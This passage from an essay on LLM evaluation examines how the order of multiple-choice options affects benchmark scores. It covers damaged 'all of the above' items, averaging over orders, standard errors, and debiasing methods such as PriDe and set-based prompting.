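Hanna and Feng found 41 items with a relational key. Suppose that three of the four rotations break each one, and that accuracy on them falls from 0.90 to 0.25. These accuracies are assumptions, not measurements. The mean score over the rotations then falls by

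$$\frac{41}{1140} \times \frac{3}{4} \times (0.90 - 0.25) = 0.0175,$$

or about 1.75 percentage points. Starting from 75.6%, GPT-4.1 mini's measured accuracy on all 78 relational items, the loss would be about 1.4 points.

Both figures are calculated as if every relational key were "all of the above". If all 41 keys were "none of the above", only one rotation in four would be doubtful, and the loss would be about 0.6 points under the original assumptions. The other 37 relational items probably add less to the loss, because their keys stay correct and the model loses credit only if it picks a relational option that has become true.

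Damaged items can also produce results that look like a preference for the last position. If all 41 keys were "all of the above", accuracy would be 2.3 points higher with the key at D than at the other positions, under the original assumptions. That alone would produce an RStd of about 1.0, compared with the 2.02 measured for GPT-4.1 mini. Evaluators who want to measure a position preference should therefore remove these items first.

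### An MMLU drop that reordering guaranteed

Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that ten open models all did worse on MMLU after the options were shuffled. They made two shuffled versions of the benchmark, keeping the letters in order. For each version, they counted the items a model got right both there and in the original, then averaged the two counts.

| Model | Original accuracy, % | Right in both versions, % | Drop, points |
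|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9 | 72.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 13.7 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 14.9 |

The paper gives these drops as relative changes, from 6.2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 27.2% for Falcon-40B-Instruct. Gupta and colleagues' measure can't rise above the original accuracy because it subtracts the items a model gets right only in the original order but doesn't add those it gets right only after the shuffle. In the earlier example with 110 losses and 108 gains among 1,000 items, ordinary accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, while their measure falls by 11. The drops therefore show how many correct answers became wrong after a shuffle, not that shuffled questions are harder.

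Damaged items could explain part of these losses, since Gupta and colleagues mention no exception for relational options in their shuffle. Such items make up about 4% of MMLU, so even if a model got all of them right before the shuffle and wrong afterwards, its score would drop by only about 4 points. Every drop in the table is larger, so something else must have contributed for every model.

A more realistic estimate is much lower. Suppose that half of the relational items have a relational key, roughly as in Hanna and Feng's sample, and that three quarters of the orders break those keys. If a model starts at its overall accuracy on these items and guesses once the key is broken, damaged keys account for about one point of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 5.0-point drop and about 0.6 points of Gemma-7B-Instruct's 13.7-point drop. This estimate again treats the keys as "all of the above", so the true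 effect is probably smaller still.

Accuracy fell most in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct dropped from 72.1% to 64.5% and Gemma-7B-Instruct from 38.9% to 22.2%. Gupta and colleagues found that the options were in a logical order in more than 95% of the original dataset, and suggest that the models may have benefited from this order. This is possible, especially when the options are numbers, but if nearly every item was in logical order, there are too few other items for a useful comparison. The models also made more mistakes in these subjects before the reordering, and less certain answers change more easily.

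### A memorized original order

A model may have seen a public benchmark question in training, with its options in the published order and perhaps with the answer. Reordering can reveal different things depending on what the model remembers.

- **The content of the answer:** a model that has memorized "Canberra" will choose it in every order. Its answers look stable, so reordering can't detect this kind of memory.
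- **The letter of the answer:** a model that has memorized "B" will tend to answer B after the options move under fixed letters. It then picks the wrong content whenever the key has left B.
- **The arrangement:** a model may do better when the whole question looks as it did in training, even if it hasn't memorized a separate answer.

To distinguish memory from a position preference, the evaluator should compare the original order with the other orders that keep the key in place. A four-option item has five of these. A random shuffle can't separate the two explanations because it also moves the key. If accuracy is clearly higher in the original order than in the other five, the arrangement itself seems to help.

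However, a sorted list of numbers could also help a model that has never seen the question, and "all of the above" makes sense only at the end, so the comparison should leave out such items. New questions by similar writers are another control, since the model can't remember them. If their original order has the same advantage, memory doesn't explain it.

If a model has memorized the published answer letters, its mistakes show a more specific pattern. This pattern can be checked on the items where a random order moved the correct answer to a different letter and the model now gets the item wrong. With four options, each of these items has three wrong letters, one of which is the published letter, so without memorization about a third of the mistakes should fall on the published letter. A general preference for A doesn't change this much if the published answers are spread evenly across the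 letters. If half of the mistakes fall on the published letter, the model has probably memorized some of the answer key.

If evaluators can read a model's token probabilities, they can also test its memory of a benchmark without asking it to answer the questions. For each four-option item with no natural order, they calculate the probability the model assigns to the whole question, including the options, in each of the 24 possible orders. By chance, the published order should be the most probable for about 4% of these items. A much higher share suggests that the model has seen the benchmark, but doesn't show that it used this memory to answer. Writers' habits can also make their own order more probable, so this test, too, needs new questions as a control.

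The Jev study provides some evidence that the models did not benefit from seeing options in a familiar order. With the options reversed, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 and gained 62, and AutoTrust-JEV-9B lost 167 and gained 170. If these models had relied heavily on the published order, we would expect clearly more losses than gains. But each option kept its identifier when it moved, so a model that had memorized the right identifier could still have chosen correctly.

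Reordering the options of an existing question removes the benefit of a remembered letter or sequence, but a model may still recognize the passage and associate it with the text of the correct options. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) built 1,604 questions with several correct answers each from existing datasets and shuffled the options, but say they can't rule out memorization because they have no access to proprietary models' training data.

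### A real preference for a place or letter

For GPT-4.1 mini, the first two checks leave at least 119 of the 231 flips unexplained, just over half. Its answers to the 100 MMLU questions never changed in Hanna and Feng's repeat test, but the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%, or 34 items in the full sample. Damaged items could account for another 78 flips.

This limit is rough, because Hanna and Feng repeated only the original order, and answers might vary more in the others. The remaining flips don't by themselves show a preference for a letter or position, since some may come from a memorized order, an unsorted list of numbers, or a tendency to choose one option when it follows another.

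One test is whether the preference predicts answers to other items. The set of orders should be balanced. The evaluator randomly splits the undamaged items in half and finds which positions attract the changing answers in the first half. If the changing answers in the second half favor the same positions, the model has a preference that extends beyond single questions. Repeating the split many times shows how much the result depends on chance.

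RStd can give a first indication of why an answer changed. It was clearly higher for GPT-4.1 mini (95% interval 1.41 to 2.73) than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.23 to 1.31), although damaged items may explain some of the difference.

If the preference is real, the evaluator still has to find out whether it is for the letter or the position. Xu and colleagues found that even the model with the least selection bias in their test, a version of Gemini, correctly selected options labeled M less often than others, with recall 6.3% below its average. M is always thirteenth when the letters are in alphabetical order, and the researchers note that they can't rule out an effect of position.

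The recall for M comes from a different mix of questions than the recall for A, which is another problem with reading this as a bias against M. Only the biomedical, legal and some of the reading questions have 13 or more options, while the news, event and toxicity questions have six or eight. A fair test would move the same correct options to and from M, then repeat the comparison with another label in thirteenth place.

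## What justifies averaging over orders

A script can average a model's accuracy over any set of orders, but the average is only worth reporting if four premises hold.

1. Every order of an item has the same key.
2. The order of the options is no part of what the test should measure.
3. The orders are balanced or random.
4. The evaluator wants the model's *expected accuracy*, meaning its accuracy averaged over all possible orders of each item.

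If they all hold, differences between one order and another are noise, and averaging reduces noise.

### Does reordering leave the tested knowledge unchanged?

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *PertEval* that reordering the options changes neither the correct answer nor the knowledge that a question tests. PertEval is a set of tools that alters benchmark questions in ways that should make no difference to someone who knows the subject. One alteration reverses the order of the option texts but leaves the letters in place. The paper sets four standards for a harmless alteration: the answer keeps its meaning, a human test-taker can reach it by the same reasoning, the question contains the same information, and the question is still clear.

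The researchers checked the alterations on questions from four MMLU subjects. GPT-4-turbo rated each kind of alteration from 1 to 5, and most averages were close to 5. Human volunteers also rated PertEval's altered questions, ten from each subject. But a high average can hide rare damage. If an alteration ruined two of 40 questions, and those two were rated 1 and the rest 5, the average would still be 4.8.

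The other check used questions that every tested model had answered correctly, as a stand-in for questions a model has mastered. When GPT-4-turbo answered these with the options reversed, its accuracy stayed the same in three subjects and fell by 2.4 points in medicine, equivalent to one extra mistake in 41 questions.

This is good evidence that reversal rarely changes the key of an easy question, but it doesn't show that every item keeps its key. When reversal moves "all of the above" to the top, the option no longer makes sense, yet a model that still picks it gets credit. The check also leaves out the questions on which models are unsure, where order matters most.

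On the full set of questions, reversing the options lowered the average accuracy of six models by 1.0 point, but only 75% of their correct answers stayed correct. That share ranged from 62% for Mistral-7B to 91% for GPT-4-turbo. Li and colleagues take these losses as a sign that a model hasn't securely mastered the material. Some may be random variation, because the researchers ran each test once, at settings that allow some randomness. Either way, the losses don't count against averaging, because the argument for it requires only that the same option be correct in every order, even if the difficulty changes.

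Whether order is part of what a test measures depends on the test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, allows averaging over versions of a prompt only if they all measure the same *construct*, the ability the test is about. To ensure this, the versions must share the task, the benchmark content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method.

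Moving the option texts of the Australian item meets these conditions. But if a test measures whether an assistant can find an entry in a long menu, the arrangement of the menu is part of the task, and averaging over arrangements would hide what the evaluator wants to know.

Averaging is harder to justify when the options are sorted numbers. Huntley and Welch thought that finding a number in a jumbled list isn't part of what a mathematics test should measure. If they are right, any difficulty the jumbling adds is an unwanted effect, and averaging doesn't cancel it because nearly every order is jumbled.

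### A model that always answers A

A poor choice of orders can give an above-chance score to a model that answers without using the question. Suppose 40% of a test's keys are at A and 20% at each of B, C and D. A model that always answers A scores 40% in the original order. If the evaluator shifts every item's options by one place, the keys that were at D move to A, and the model scores 20%. It also scores 20% after each of the other two shifts, so its average over the four rotations is 25%.

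The table compares this model with three others. The last column gives credit only when the model is right in all four rotations.

| Model | Original order | Average over four rotations | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Has a 95% chance of being right each time, independently | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| Always right on 81% of items, always wrong on the rest | 81% | 81% | 81% |

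The first model scores 15 points higher than the random guesser in the original order, although neither uses the content of the options. Averaging over orders correctly gives them equal scores. All-or-nothing credit brings both close to zero, but it also gives the last two models the same 81%, even though one of them is right far more often.

The random guesser's 0.4% is one quarter to the fourth power. PertEval's main score uses a milder version of the same rule, requiring correct answers to both the original question and one altered version. A random guesser would pass one in 16 four-option items, or 6.25%.

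Averaging over balanced orders is justified for a different reason than averaging over random ones. The average over a balanced set equals the average over all orders if the model's success on an item depends only on the key's position, but the two can differ if success also depends on which option comes directly above the key.

Using a random order requires no assumption about how the model chooses. The expected score is by definition the average over all orders, but a single draw may score above or below that average. An evaluator can keep the same expected score and also put every option in every position once by drawing a random order for each item and running all rotations of that order.

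The orders have to be drawn independently of the results. If the evaluator tries ten random seeds and reports only the seed with the highest score, the reported orders are no longer a random sample, even though a random number generator produced each of them.

### Expected accuracy and other quantities

Even with sound items and well-chosen orders, an evaluator may need a measure other than expected accuracy. Comparing a new model with published scores requires its accuracy in the published order. The share of items that a model gets right in every order shows how many it can answer reliably.

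Evaluators face a similar choice about the items. They may want to know how a model does on a particular set of 1,000 questions, or how it would do on the wider class of questions they come from. Messing notes that the US standards agency NIST makes this distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Averaging over orders helps with both, but much more with accuracy on the 1,000 questions.

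### How more orders reduce the error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger collection. It splits the uncertainty of the score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from variation in the answers to each question. The same split works when that variation comes from reordering the options.

Let $x_i$ be the share of all possible orders in which the model gets item $i$ right. Suppose the evaluator tests $N$ items and independently draws $M$ random orders for each. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the variance of the average score is

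$$\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{orders}}}{NM}.$$

Here $V_{\text{items}}$ is the variance of $x_i$ across items, and $V_{\text{orders}}$ is the average of $x_i(1 - x_i)$. An item that the model gets right in every order or wrong in every order adds nothing to $V_{\text{orders}}$, while one it gets right in half of them adds the most. $M$ appears only in the $V_{\text{orders}}$ term, so extra orders can't reduce the $V_{\text{items}}$ term.

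Suppose a model gets 60% of items right in every order, 20% wrong in every order, and 20% right in half of the orders. Its expected accuracy is 70%. The two variances are

$$V_{\text{items}} = 0.6 \times 1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.5^2 - 0.7^2 = 0.16, \qquad V_{\text{orders}} = 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05.$$

The table gives the standard error of the score in percentage points. The last column includes only the variation from orders, because the set of questions is fixed.

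| Items | Random orders per item | Calls | Error for the wider class of questions | Error for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 24,000 | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

Using four orders instead of one halves the error for a fixed set of questions but barely changes the error for the wider class of questions. For the wider class, an evaluator with 4,000 calls does better with 4,000 items in one order each than with 1,000 items in four orders each. Once the test includes every available item, the evaluator can only add orders.

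Messing found a similar pattern with 200 MMLU questions and several versions of the prompt. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the score, while all the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%. His method therefore used its calls on new questions first and added new prompts only after the questions ran out. When many calls were available, its error was about half that of a test that used a single prompt throughout. Option order may account for a larger share of the variance than prompt wording does, especially in small models.

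Rotations can leave less error from orders than the formula implies, because the formula assumes independent draws. If success depends only on the key's position, four rotations give $x_i$ exactly.

The evaluator can also do worse than the formula predicts by using the same rearrangement for every item. In the test with 40% of its keys at A, shifting every item by one place gives the always-A model 20%, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't change that score. Messing's formula for prompts has a separate term for such shared effects, and this term shrinks with the number of versions but not with the number of items. If the script draws a new order for each item, the model's score approaches 25% as the number of items grows.

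Models that answer the same prompt differently each time add another source of variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this *prediction variance*, as opposed to the *data variance* that comes from the questions. If the evaluator makes one call per order, random variation and the effect of order both contribute to the variation within an item, and averaging over more calls reduces both.

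### Why the error has to be calculated by item

A model's answers to the same question in four orders are not independent evidence. If the model never changes its answer, the other three orders add no information about how it would do on new questions. In that case, a script that treats 1,000 items in four orders as 4,000 separate questions will report half the correct standard error.

To avoid this, Miller recommends averaging within each question first. Let $m_i$ be the share of the tested orders in which the model gets item $i$ right, and let $\bar m$ be the mean of these shares. The standard error is then

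$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i - \bar m)^2}{N(N-1)}}.$$

For the model with 70% accuracy, four random orders of 1,000 items give a standard error of 1.31 points, so the 95% interval is about ±2.6 points. Treating the answers as 4,000 separate questions would give a standard error of 0.72 points and an interval of about ±1.4 points. Two models whose scores differ by two points could then look clearly different when they aren't.

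Items can also depend on each other. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller treats such questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. An evaluator who reorders the options of such a test should therefore group the answers by passage when calculating the standard error, which also keeps all the orders of an item together.

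An evaluator comparing two models should give both the same items in the same orders, then subtract one model's $m_i$ from the other's on each item and calculate the standard error of these differences. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation between items cancels. If both models also favor A, some of the random variation from which orders were drawn cancels too.

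### Why averaging cannot repair a damaged item

Averaging reduces errors that are positive in some samples and negative in others. A damaged item usually causes an error in one direction, which averaging does not remove.

Consider a four-option item whose key is "all of the above". Suppose a model picks the key whenever it is last and guesses evenly among the four options otherwise, because no option is then fully correct. In the original order, it always gets the item right. The key is last in a quarter of the orders, so its average over all orders is

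$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.44.$$

The average over four rotations is also 0.44. Running all 24 orders, or running each of them 100 times, brings the result closer to 0.44, not to 1. Averaging makes the measurement worse here because the original order was sound and most of the added ones aren't.

For a whole benchmark, let $T$ be the model's expected accuracy if all the items were sound, $d$ the share of damaged items, and $e$ the average error on each of them. The averaged score then has an expected value of

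$$T + d \times e,$$

which includes neither $N$ nor $M$. With more items and more orders, the standard error shrinks around the wrong value. If the model with 70% accuracy took a test as long as MMLU in four random orders per item, its standard error would be about 0.35 points. An error of one point from damaged items, which is plausible given the estimates for MMLU, would be nearly three times as large, and the reported interval would give no hint of it.

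Averaging over orders also can't correct a wrong answer key. A model that picks the right answer in every order is marked wrong each time, so it averages zero on that item however many orders the evaluator runs.

### The average score and the combined answer

The phrase "averaged over orders" can describe two measurements. In one, the evaluator scores each response separately and averages the scores. This average estimates how often the model will be right when it is given a question once, in a random order.

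In the other approach, the evaluator combines the responses into one answer per item and scores that answer. This measures the model together with the combining procedure. A majority vote gives full credit when three of four answers are right, but it can also lower the score. If the model is right once and picks the same wrong option three times, the average score is 0.25 and the majority vote scores 0.

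Combining the probabilities from four rotations of the answer options raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by about five points. A company should expect that gain only if it also plans to call the model four times per question and combine the probabilities, rather than call it once.

Ok and colleagues point out that a majority vote over a fixed set of orders has a flip rate of zero by construction. The vote produces one answer for the whole set, so there is no second answer to differ from it. The zero flip rate therefore doesn't show that the model itself has become less sensitive to order.

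### Objections to averaging

*Users see one order.* Averaging over orders is still useful when different users list their options in different orders, because expected accuracy predicts how often the model will be right across those users. It doesn't predict whether a particular answer is right. Averaging is harder to justify when the order in use is known. If a hospital form always lists "emergency" first, the evaluator should test the model with "emergency" first, since its accuracy in the other orders is irrelevant to that form.

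The worst order may matter more than the average if somebody can choose the order to get a particular answer, such as a seller who decides where its own product appears in a list. An average can hide this danger. With each item in its most harmful order, GPT-4's score on abstract algebra was less than half its original score.

All-or-nothing credit addresses this concern, because a model gets an item right in its worst order only if it gets it right in every order. If the model's answers don't vary at random, all-or-nothing credit over all 24 orders equals its accuracy when an opponent picks the worst order for each item. Over four rotations, it is an upper limit on that accuracy, since the model may fail in one of the 20 untested orders. But when nobody chooses the order to cause mistakes, the worst case is too pessimistic, and the average is the better summary.

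A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and combining its responses can make this more common. Ok and colleagues measured this effect by applying the reversal product to every rotation, so each item still had one answer per rotation and those answers could differ. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average, but the share of *stable-wrong* items, on which the model picks the same wrong option in every rotation, rose by 6.2 points.

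The two figures are compatible because much of the effect on accuracy cancels out. On average, 15.9% of items stopped flipping, and about two in five of these settled on a wrong option. An item that was right in half of its rotations gains half of full credit if it settles on the correct option and loses the same amount if it settles on a wrong one.

Only some of the 6.2 points are losses, because about two in five of the newly stable-wrong items had already been wrong in every rotation, with the model switching between wrong options. In nine cases out of ten, the new stable answer was the option the model had already chosen most often, so the product mostly made an existing mistake consistent. Reporting only the lower flip rate would present all of this as an improvement, so evaluators should report accuracy and the stable-wrong share alongside it.

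Even a stable, correct answer may reflect less knowledge than it appears to. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in every order, then asked the model to judge each option separately as true or false. On the MMLU questions, without worked examples, GPT-4o accepted the correct option 95% of the time but rejected the wrong ones only 73% of the time. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the correct options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones.

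Wang and colleagues suggest that models may choose the least incorrect option without regarding the others as false. Their test probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a wrong option in a "best answer" question can be partly true on its own, and a model may tend to say yes. But testing more orders couldn't have revealed this weakness, because the models had already passed in every order. Messing distinguishes *reliability*, how little a measurement varies, from *validity*, whether it measures the right thing. Averaging over orders improves reliability, but the evaluator has to ask a different question to find out whether a model knows that the wrong options are wrong.

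## Removing the effect of order without averaging

Running every item in four rotations takes four times as many model calls, and rotation can break relational items. Some methods instead correct the answer from a single order, hide the order from the model, or train the model to ignore it. Asking the model to ignore the order doesn't work well. When Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, its RStd on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1.

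### Dividing out the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, estimates how much a model favors each letter and removes that preference from its answers. It has four steps.

1. Pick a small random sample of the items, such as 5%, and run them in all rotations.
2. For each sampled item, average the log-probability of each *letter* over the rotations, and convert the averages into probabilities that add up to one.
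3. Average these probabilities over the sampled items. The result is the *prior*, the model's estimated preference for each letter.
4. Run every other item once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

For 1,000 four-option items, this takes 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 calls instead of 4,000. It doesn't require the answer key.

In the additive model of the bias used earlier, averaging by content over all rotations cancels the letter bonuses $b_r$. PriDe averages by letter instead, which cancels the content scores $u_j$, because each letter holds every content once:

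$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\pi} \log p_\pi(r) = b_r + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} u_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\pi} \log Z_\pi.$$

Only $b_r$ differs between letters. In the earlier example, where A had a bonus of 0.8, the prior is 0.43 for A and 0.19 for each other letter. Dividing by the prior lowers Sydney's total at A from 1.4 to 0.6 relative to the others, so Canberra has the highest total, 1.0.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PriDe mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two choices. A prior estimated on one subject area also worked on others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different.

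The derivation assumes that the model's belief about an option doesn't depend on the order. This is false for relational options. If a model correctly assigns "all of the above" a high probability when it is last, at D, and a low probability elsewhere, the extra probability at D looks like a preference for D. The evaluator should therefore sample only from items whose options can be freely shuffled.

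The remaining items can stay in their original order, so relational options keep their meaning. This should make PriDe useful for items with a pinned "none of the above", where rotating the other options can't remove a model's preference for D.

### Why answers still change after the correction

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with the reversal product, which combines an order with its reversal. The table shows averages over their benchmarks with at least three options. The accuracy range is the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when every key is moved to each letter in turn.

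| Method | Accuracy range, points | Model pairs that swap ranks between rotations | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | 15.4% | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 |

PriDe narrowed the accuracy range almost as much as the reversal product did, but it left the flip rate and the rank swaps unchanged. The reversal product removed about a third of the flips. A simpler correction, dividing by each letter's average probability, gave much the same result as PriDe, with an accuracy range of 8.2 points and 15.4% of pairs swapping ranks.

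The accuracy range can shrink even if the number of flips doesn't fall, because the range depends partly on which options the model picks when its answer changes. After the correction, for example, those answers favor A less but still change. Under PriDe, slightly more items stopped flipping than started.

If the model's letter preference were the same on every item, PriDe would remove the flips too. But if the model favors A by only 0.3 on average across the sampled items and by 0.8 on the Australian item, Sydney still scores 1.1 in the original order after the correction and beats Canberra. Ok and colleagues don't determine how much of the remaining flipping comes from such differences between items and how much from errors in PriDe's estimate.

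An experiment in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* suggests that differences between items matter a lot. It measured order sensitivity as the average distance between a model's probabilities for the options under two orders, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The results below are for Llama-2-7B on RACE++, a set of English reading questions.

| Correction | Accuracy | Order sensitivity |
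|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 0.67 |
| One set of letter weights for all questions | 61.9% | 0.58 |
| Separate letter weights for each question | 66.7% | 0.35 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 68.3% | 0 |

Separate weights for each question did much better than shared ones, so the model's preference varied from question to question. Separate weights require all 24 orders of each question, so they are useful for analysis but don't save calls. Sensitivity was still 0.35 with separate weights, which a fixed letter preference within each question can't explain. The model may also have reacted to which option came after which.

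### Hiding the order from the model

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) presents Set-Based Prompting, which removes information about the options' order before the model can use it. A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A *position encoding* marks each token's place in the series, and an *attention mask* controls which other tokens the model can use when processing it. Normally, the model can use everything before a token but nothing after it, so it can read the last option in light of the first, but not the reverse.

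Set-Based Prompting changes both the position numbers and the attention mask. It starts every option at the same position number, so if the stem of the Australian item ends at position 10, Sydney, Canberra, Perth and Hobart all start at 11. The new mask stops the tokens of one option from attending to those of another, but the text after the list can attend to all the options.

For each token, the model adds up weighted contributions from the tokens it can use, and a sum is the same in any order. If the positions and the mask also don't depend on the order of the options, the output can't depend on it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and the method needs no retraining.

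The guarantee covers moving whole options, including any letters attached to them. If the letters stay fixed while the contents move, "A. Sydney" becomes "A. Hobart", which is a different option, so a model's preference for the letter A could still change the answer. The evaluator can prevent this by leaving out the letters, but this usually lowered accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that the effect on accuracy is small and usually within the variation that ordinary reordering causes. If a model's score moves by 20 points with the order, a loss within that variation could still be large. They expected some loss because the model can't compare the options with each other until it reaches the text after them, and because it wasn't trained on such input. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) addresses the second problem by training models on input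 in this format.

The design of such a model limits what "above" can mean to it, though this is an inference and not a test result. While the model processes "none of the above", the only text above it is the stem and the instructions. Later tokens can draw on all four options but can't tell which came first. The phrase therefore can't single out some of the options by their position. At best, the model reads it as "none of the other options", which is what the writer usually meant. "Both A and B" can still work if each option keeps its letter, but it has nothing to refer to without the letters.

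An item that depends on the order of its options has no good answer in this format. For example, the model can't identify the first prime number in the list. The format also makes a sorted list of numbers identical to a shuffled one, so any help from sorting disappears.

### Scoring one option at a time

Hanna and Feng's method also hides the order, by showing the model one option at a time. The model scores each option from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring option becomes the answer. This takes four requests per four-option item, the same number as running all four rotations.

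The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of ordinary letter answers on MMLU.

| Model | All 1,140 items: letter / one at a time | 78 relational items: letter / one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% / 82.5% | 75.6% / 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% / 85.9% | 83.3% / 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% / 67.5% | 64.1% / 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% / 55.9% | 57.7% / 46.2% |

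On the relational items, every model did 12 to 23 points worse when it saw one option at a time. This is expected, because an option like "all of the above" refers to other options that the model can't see. Without these 78 items, GPT-4.1 mini would have gained about 2.4 points from the method instead of 0.7.

Rewriting "none of the above" as "none of the other options" makes an item safe to shuffle, but it doesn't help with this method because the model still can't see the other options. Replacing letters with the contents of the options they refer to is more promising, but it isn't always enough. In the prime-number item, "A and C" becomes "2 and 3", which a model can judge alone. But the model may score "2" just as high, since 2 is also prime, and it would have to compare the two options to see that "2 and 3" is more complete.

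Tied scores are a problem on ordinary items too. GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B nearly always gave scores in multiples of five. On about a fifth of MMLU items for Qwen and Llama, the correct answer was among several options tied for first. Qwen's accuracy could have been from 59.6% to 78.3%, depending on how those ties were broken. Hanna and Feng broke ties by a fixed rule that ignored position.

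### Asking first and showing the options later

A model can also answer the question before it sees any options, and a second step then finds the option that best matches its answer. Hanna and Feng tested two kinds of matching. In one, the same model received its answer and the list of options and picked the closest option. In the other, a program looked for an option identical to the answer, then for one that contained the answer or was contained in it, and finally for the option closest in meaning according to a small language model that converts text into numbers.

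They also ran both kinds of matching on answers the model wrote with the options in view. The table shows the accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Options hidden, matched by program | Options hidden, matched by model | Options visible, matched by program | Options visible, matched by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.7% | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.7% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 83.0% |
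| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 59.4% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

When the options were hidden and a program matched each answer to an option, no answer flipped, because neither step used the order. But accuracy was 22 to 40 points lower than with ordinary letter answers. Failed matches explain only part of this loss. The program found no usable match for 155 of GPT-4.1 mini's 1,140 answers, and accuracy among the other 985 was only 54%.

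The program did far better when the model had seen the options, so matching by similarity can work to some extent. Hanna and Feng suggest that answers written without seeing the options are worded too differently to be matched to them. Some stems, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", are also incomplete without their options.

Using the model as the matcher recovered most of the accuracy but also brought back the effect of order, because the model sees the list of options in the second step.

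Relational options, such as "A and C", are probably hard for the program. Someone who writes "2 and 3" has answered the prime-number question correctly, but that text doesn't resemble "A and C". A model can work out which options the letters refer to from the list, but if the evaluator rotates the list, the letters no longer refer to the same options, just as in an ordinary test.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, drop the options altogether. The tested model writes a free answer, and a second language model decides whether it matches the reference answer. Because there are no options, their order can't affect the score. They report that multiple-choice scoring and grading by a language model without the reference answer both agree poorly with human grading. The rankings of several models changed significantly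 under answer matching.

This is a strong argument for evaluators who mainly want to know whether a model can produce the right answer. It doesn't help those who need a multiple-choice score, because the model no longer chooses between given options or has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. The item also needs a reference answer that makes sense on its own. "All of the above" would have to become a list of the answers it covers, and an incomplete stem would need rewriting.

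### Training a model to ignore the order

Training can move the extra computation from the test to an earlier stage. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* averages the answers of a large model, the *teacher*, over many orders. It then trains a much smaller model, the *student*, to predict that average from a single random order. The training needs questions but no answer keys.

On RACE++, the teacher was Llama-2-7B, which scored 61.2% in one order and 68.3% when averaged over all 24. The best student had 330 million parameters and scored 47.9% by itself. A second version of the student, which also received one answer from the teacher and learned to correct it, scored 68.1%, nearly as much as the averaged teacher. Its order sensitivity was 0.25, compared with the teacher's 0.67.

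A smaller student had an order sensitivity of 0.05 but scored 26.9%, close to guessing. Like the program that matched answers by similarity, it was consistent across orders but often wrong.

The student is a different model from the teacher, so its score can't be used as the teacher's. The method is better suited to a company that wants cheap, steadier answers to one kind of question than to an evaluator who wants to measure a given model. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* trained and tested the students on the same kinds of task and did not check whether they worked on other kinds.

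Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train the model itself in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several answers to a prompt and learns from those that earn more than the group's average reward. It usually treats each order of a question as a separate prompt, so there is no penalty for doing better in one order than in another.

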